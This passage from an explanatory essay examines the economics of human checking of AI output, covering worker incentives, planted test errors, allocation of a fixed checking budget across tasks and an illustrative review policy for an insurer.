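In this example, checking decreases gradually and stops at 97.5% accuracy. The sudden switch in the model by Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi comes earlier, when the worker chooses between working by hand and using the AI. If giving the AI one task makes the worker better off on average, giving it a second similar task adds the same average benefit, so the worker gives it all of these tasks or none.

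In the main numerical example, the worker succeeds at 75% of tasks and the AI at 65%, and the difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker. A worker who gives a task to the AI without checking loses 10% of 14, or 1.4, on average, but saves the time the task would have taken. A worker whose time per task is worth 1.3 does everything by hand, while one whose time is worth 1.5 and who is poor at spotting errors gives everything to the AI and checks nothing. A small change in workload could move a person from the first group to the second, and their success rate would drop from 75% to 65% without a gradual decline that a manager could notice.

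A better AI can cause the same drop. If its success rate rises to 70%, a worker loses only 0.7 by giving it a task and not checking the result. Workers who are poor at spotting errors and whose time is worth between 0.7 and 1.4 now switch to the AI, and their success rate falls from 75% to 70%. Those who were already using the AI improve from 65% to 70%, so the overall effect depends on how many people are in each group. Training can also backfire if it makes people just good enough at checking to start using the AI, but not good enough to match their earlier success rate.

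The employer may want a different amount of checking because it has more to lose. In the same example, the difference between success and failure is worth 26 to the employer, and the employer bears only 30% of the cost of the worker's effort. When the worker whose time is worth 1.5 switches to unchecked AI, the worker gains 0.1 per task and the employer loses 2.15. The two can also disagree about how carefully to check. In the example with the table, an employer that valued each caught error at 40 instead of 8 would want an effort of 0.28 even at 98% accuracy, although the worker would prefer none.

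One remedy is to pay the worker for checking. At 98% accuracy, a reward of 0.8 per unit of effort would raise the worker's effort to 0.28 and cost about 0.22 per task. But the employer has to be able to observe the effort. If it pays for time spent on a page, the worker may spend longer there without checking more carefully.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi show how to fit their model to real data, using one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible conditions in 44.7% of cases without the AI and 39.5% with it. The AI alone matched them in 36.8%. In the model, the gap between 39.5% and 36.8% comes from AI errors that the clinician caught, and the estimate is that the clinician catches about 9% of the AI's errors.

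That gap is a single case, 15 correct readings against 14. The calculation also assumes that the clinician started from the AI's answer and never changed a correct answer to a wrong one. A clinician who fixed four of the AI's errors and introduced three new ones would get the same 9%. The researchers present the exercise as an illustration, not as evidence that the model is right, which seems fair.

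### When people misjudge the AI

A worker's effort depends on how accurate they think the AI is. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) model people who divide limited time among projects. If they know how good the AI is, a better AI improves their total results. If they overrate it, they may cut their effort so much that a better AI makes the results worse. If they underrate it, their results still improve as the AI gets better, but more slowly.

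The figures in the first table show how this can happen. Suppose an AI is 90% accurate and the worker thinks it is 95% accurate. The worker spends 0.14 on each task and catches half of the errors, so 50 errors per 1,000 tasks get through. A new version is 93% accurate, but its fluent answers convince the worker that it is 98% accurate. The worker stops checking, and 70 errors per 1,000 tasks get through.

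Telling people the AI's true accuracy would solve the problem in this example, since a worker who knew the new version was 93% accurate would let only 25 errors through. It wouldn't help with the employer's larger losses, because a worker who knows that an AI is 98% accurate still has no personal reason to check it.

### Paying for accuracy

An employer might try to give workers a reason to check the AI's work by paying them for correct results. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that this becomes more expensive as the AI improves, a problem they call the human-AI contracting paradox. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, published by their own school, Wharton, explains that when errors are rare, a reviewer spends nearly all their effort on output that was already right, so the pay needed to keep them attentive rises sharply. An organisation may then prefer to delay adopting the AI,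 use it without oversight, or even choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, extend this argument. Suppose a worker who spends effort s catches an AI error with probability s, and the effort costs them s²/2. The employer pays a reward R for each correct result. Without any checking, the result is correct with probability 1 − p. Checking raises this by p × s, so the worker's expected payoff is

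R × (1 − p + p × s) − s²/2

A little more effort earns the worker p × R and costs s, so they choose s = p × R. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time and the employer wants effort of 0.5, the reward has to be 50. Almost all of that money pays for answers the AI got right by itself. The worker's effort costs them only 0.125 per task, and it corrects one result in 200.

Yin and colleagues prove that the problem affects any pay rule that depends only on how often a worker's results are right. That includes random spot checks, bonuses for overall accuracy and comparisons with colleagues' answers. If pay is proportional to accuracy, it has to grow at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. For more elaborate rules, the proven lower limit on pay grows with the logarithm of 1/p. Reducing the error rate from 1% to 0.01% doubles this limit, whereas it multiplies the limit for proportional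 pay by 100.

The proof for elaborate rules requires a single rule to work at every error rate. An employer who knew that the AI was wrong 1% of the time could do better by offering one bonus of 2,500 if a batch of 10,000 tasks had no more than 60 errors. An unchecked batch would have about 100 errors and a half-checked batch about 50, so the bonus would give the worker a strong reason to check and would cost the employer at most 0.25 per task. But to count the errors, the employer would have to know the right answer to all 10,000 tasks, and would then have little need for the worker.

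The result also depends on pay never being negative. If the employer could fine the worker 50 for each error that got through, the worker would choose the same effort of 0.5, and the fines would average only 0.25 per task. Few employers can impose such fines, but legal liability and the fear of losing a job work somewhat like them. The workers in the model also care only about money and effort, whereas a nurse may check a dose because a patient could be harmed. So the model probably describes anonymous online annotators better than it does hospital staff.

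Another response is to stop asking people to check cases the AI is confident about. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*) found that people put in less effort when they saw confident AI predictions. In the 2025 version of the paper, the best policy was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and give people the rest, along with its prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of this division. The policy saves effort, but nobody catches the AI's confident mistakes.

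### Planted errors as a regular incentive

Yin and colleagues propose paying people to catch errors that the software plants in a small random share of tasks. The employer already knows the right answer to these tasks and pays a bonus if the worker gives it. Workers know how often errors are planted and how large the bonus is, but not which tasks are tests.

If the planted share is ρ and the bonus is b, the worker's expected payoff is ρ × b × s − s²/2, which is highest when effort is s = ρ × b. This effort no longer depends on the AI's own error rate. With planted errors in 5% of tasks and a bonus of 10, the worker chooses an effort of 0.5 and catches half of the planted errors, so the bonus costs 0.05 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.25 per task on average.

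| AI's own error rate | Reward per correct task, if paying for accuracy | Average bonus per task, with planted errors | Bonus paid per real error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 0.25 | 5 |
| 1% | 50 | 0.25 | 53 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 0.25 | 526 |

Effort is 0.5 in all three rows. The last column shows that, even with planted errors, the employer pays the same bonus to catch fewer real errors as the AI improves. If a real error costs the employer 200, the scheme is worth paying for at an error rate of 1% but not at 0.1%. Planted errors make people check, but the employer still needs the basic rule to decide whether people should check.

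The employer can choose between many small bonuses and a few large ones. Planting errors in 1% of tasks with a bonus of 50 produces the same effort, at the same average cost, as planting them in 5% of tasks with a bonus of 10, and it needs a fifth as many test cases. But it provides a fifth as much data on how often people catch errors, and some people may ignore a large but unlikely bonus.

Yin and colleagues tested their method only in simulations, so their results don't show how real annotators would react. They used data from a survey after the 2020 US election and from research on proteins, and simulated workers who responded to bonuses as assumed in their model. To produce equally precise estimates, their method needed about 80% less money than the alternatives on the survey and 70% less on the proteins. Under the alternatives, the employer had to pay for accuracy, so the savings mostly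 follow from the theory. The method still did better than the alternatives when the simulated workers responded only a quarter to three quarters as strongly as the employer expected.

### Objections to planted errors

Workers may learn to recognise most of the planted errors. Suppose they do, and believe that an ordinary-looking task has only a 1% chance of being a test. With a bonus of 10, their effort on those tasks falls from 0.5 to 0.1. They still catch nearly all of the obvious planted errors, so the employer records excellent checking while most real errors get through.

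Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real mistakes the AI has made, because they look like its other mistakes. This requires a large enough stock of old errors, and a new version of the AI may make different ones. Invented errors are easier to produce but harder to get right. If an AI measures a lung nodule at 6 mm and the software changes this to 7 mm, a careful radiologist may reasonably accept it. If the software changes it to 30 mm, the radiologist can spot the error without looking closely. Recognisable errors are less of a problem in work such as proofreading, where people have to read carefully to find any error.

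A planted error could also end up in real work. Suppose an AI is wrong 1% of the time and the employer plants errors in 5% of 10,000 tasks. Workers who catch half of all errors would correct about 48 of the AI's own errors and miss 250 planted ones. If the software failed to remove the missed plants, the scheme would add about five times as many errors as it prevented. Planting errors in closed cases is much safer, because no customer or patient is waiting for the result. The software should keep these cases separate from live records, even though they look the same on screen.

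The third objection is that people may lose trust in the AI. With the planted errors, an AI that is wrong 1% of the time appears to be wrong almost 6% of the time. The model assumes that people never change a correct answer to a wrong one. If suspicious workers wrongly changed 1% of the AI's correct answers, they would introduce about 94 errors in 10,000 tasks, twice as many as they catch. An employer can watch for this by also including old cases that the AI answered correctly, and paying the bonus when workers leave those answers unchanged.

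*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) also traces over-reliance to incentives that don't reward checking. But it found that varying the bonus with the situation could make people rely less on the AI even when it was clearly better than them. A simple, fixed bonus that everyone understands seems safer.

People may also resent being tested, but the scheme doesn't require deceiving them about whether tests exist, since it works only if they know about the tests. The employer needs to keep the results from being used to rank individuals, because a short test is as imprecise here as it is for radiologists.

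### Dividing a fixed number of checks

An employer can't always buy more checking. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) points out that when the items need more total time than reviewers have, some get no review or all of them get less. Naito cites evidence that patent examiners who had less time per application after a promotion searched less and granted more patents, of lower average validity. If the work keeps growing, hiring only delays the overload. At 30% growth a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays it by 2.6 years. Naito would therefore limit how much material enters review in fields where anyone can submit it.

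When the total amount of checking is fixed, checking one item means giving up the benefit of checking another. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) studies how to divide a fixed number of human answers among many tasks when nobody knows in advance how reliable the AI is on each. The aim is to estimate averages, such as the average severity of damage in each type of insurance claim, not to correct individual answers.

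Their method builds on prediction-powered inference, a way of combining many cheap AI answers with a few human ones. In its simplest form,

estimate = AI's average over all cases + average of (human answer − AI answer) over the checked cases

Suppose an AI rates the damage in 50,000 storm claims from 0 to 100, and its ratings average 50. Staff rate a random 200 of the same claims without seeing the AI's ratings, and their ratings are on average 10 points higher than the AI's for those claims. Adding this difference to the AI's overall average gives an estimate of 60.

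The number of human answers needed depends on how much the differences vary. If the AI is 10 points too low on every claim, a few checks are enough to correct it. If it is 40 points too low on some claims and 20 too high on others, the insurer needs many more, and would even if the AI's errors averaged out to zero.

A refined version gives the AI's answers a weight λ between 0, which ignores the AI, and 1, which gives the formula above. The best weight minimizes the variance of (human answer − λ × AI answer). Ye and colleagues call this minimum variance the rectification difficulty, A. With n human answers and a very large number of AI answers, the variance of the estimate is A/n.

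If the insurer knew A for every type of claim, the best number of human answers for each would be proportional to

√(w × A / c)

where w is how much the type matters and c is the cost of one human answer. For example, suppose the insurer can afford 300 answers for two equally important types with difficulties of 4 and 1. The harder type should get 200 answers and the easier one 100. The total variance is then 4/200 + 1/100 = 0.030. Splitting the answers equally gives 0.033, and so does giving the harder type four times as many. The square root appears because each extra answer helps less than the one before.

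The insurer doesn't know A at the start, so the method estimates it along the way. It first collects a few human answers for every task. It then repeatedly chooses the task where one more answer seems likely to reduce the error most for its cost, and updates that task's estimated difficulty. The method adds a margin to the estimated difficulty of tasks with few answers. Without this margin, a hard task that happened to look easy in its first three answers might never get a fourth.

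### How well the division works

Ye and colleagues first tested the method on 100 simulated survey questions, on which the AI's quality varied widely. With 2,000 human answers, the method's error was about a quarter lower than that of an equal split. It matched the equal split's error with up to 22.7% fewer answers.

The gains were much smaller with real answers. The researchers used 68 multiple-choice questions from a survey of more than 2,000 people. An older model, GPT-4.1-mini, had predicted each person's answers from what was known about them. The table shows the total squared error over all questions, multiplied by 100.

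| Human answers | No AI, equal split | With AI, equal split | With AI, learned split | With AI, best possible split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 51.2 | 50.3 | 50.8 | 45.5 |
| 2,000 | 25.8 | 25.2 | 24.5 | 22.9 |
| 3,000 | 17.1 | 16.7 | 16.0 | 15.2 |
| 4,000 | 12.8 | 12.4 | 11.9 | 11.4 |

Using the AI reduced the error by only 2% to 3% when answers were split equally across the questions. On 21 of the 68 questions, the AI had given everyone the same answer, which can't help explain why people differ. Learning which questions to check more reduced the error by another 3% to 4% at the larger budgets, but an equal split was better below about 1,650 answers, or 24 per question.

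The method did poorly with few answers because it used the same answers to estimate the result and to decide which questions needed more answers. If the first people asked a yes-or-no question all happen to say yes, the answers appear not to vary. The method then assigns fewer people to that question, although the estimate is still far off. A team with only ten or twenty checks per task would probably do as well by dividing them equally.

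The advantage grew when some questions mattered more than others. In invented scenarios where importance, cost and difficulty varied together, the error was up to 40% lower than with an equal split. An organisation may therefore gain more from deciding which errors matter most than from learning exactly where its AI is unreliable.

### When the checkers have seen the AI's answers

The method requires independent human answers. If checkers see the AI's answers first, they shift their own towards them, as the annotators did when they saw GPT-4's suggestions while labelling quotes. The method then goes wrong in two ways.

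Suppose the staff rating storm claims see the AI's scores and move 60% of the way towards them. If the AI's average score is 50 and the staff would have averaged 60 without seeing it, they now average 54. Collecting more ratings makes this estimate look more precise without moving it any closer to 60.

The checkers also make the AI look more reliable than it is. Every difference between their scores and the AI's shrinks to 40% of its true size, so the variance of the differences shrinks to 16%. The square-root rule then gives the storm claims only 40% of the weight they should have. If staff rate another type of claim without seeing the AI's scores, the method moves checks to that type from the storm claims, where the AI has influenced people's judgment more.

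Yin and colleagues derive a correction for annotators who see the AI's answers. If people catch only a share q of its errors, the average difference between their answers and the AI's shrinks to q times its true size, so the correction is to divide by q. In the storm example, dividing 4 by 0.4 recovers the missing 10 points. But the employer has to know q. If it thinks q is 0.5 when it is really 0.4, the correction is 8 points and the estimate is 58. The employer can estimate q by planting errors, but the result will be too high if people recognise them. A sample of ratings from people who haven't seen the AI's scores gives the answer directly.

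### An illustrative policy

The following policy for the insurer with 10,000 claims a month is an untested illustration. It combines a small sample of claims assessed without AI, planted errors, and extra checks where a mistake would be costly.

| Part | Claims per month | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided sample | 200 random claims, with the AI's output hidden | Measure the AI's error rate and its effect on decisions |
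| Planted errors | 100 closed claims with a wrong recommendation and 100 with a correct one | Measure how often staff accept errors or reject good advice, and reward checking |
| Extra checks | All claims above a loss threshold and 100 random ones below it | Prevent costly mistakes and look for unexpected ones |

The unaided sample is a form of random withholding. Experts determine the right answer for each claim without seeing the AI's hidden recommendation or the staff's decision. Staff know that the queue contains closed claims and receive a small bonus for each one they handle correctly. The software has to change the dates on these claims, or staff will recognise them.

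Suppose the AI is wrong on six of the 200 claims, or 3%, and staff accept 40 of the 100 planted errors. An extra check costs $8 and catches 70% of the errors that reach it. If L is the loss from a wrong decision, the check is worth its cost when 0.03 × 0.4 × 0.7 × L is more than $8, so L has to be more than about $950. The insurer would send every claim with an L above that threshold to a second reviewer, who sees neither the AI's recommendation nor the first decision. L should include harm to the customer, such as the cost of repairs that a wrongly refused claim would have covered.

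After one month, this threshold is only a rough guide. Six errors in 200 claims could easily come from an AI that is wrong 1% of the time or 6% of the time, so the threshold could be anywhere from about $500 to $2,900. If the error rate stayed the same for a year, the insurer would have 2,400 unaided claims and could narrow the range to roughly $750 to $1,200. Until then, it could use the lower end for decisions that are hard to reverse. It should also lower the threshold to allow for the mistakes staff make on their own, which it can see in the unaided sample.

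The insurer would need to repeat the measurements whenever the AI changed. If a new version halved the AI's error rate but staff accepted 80% of its errors instead of 40%, the threshold should stay at $950.
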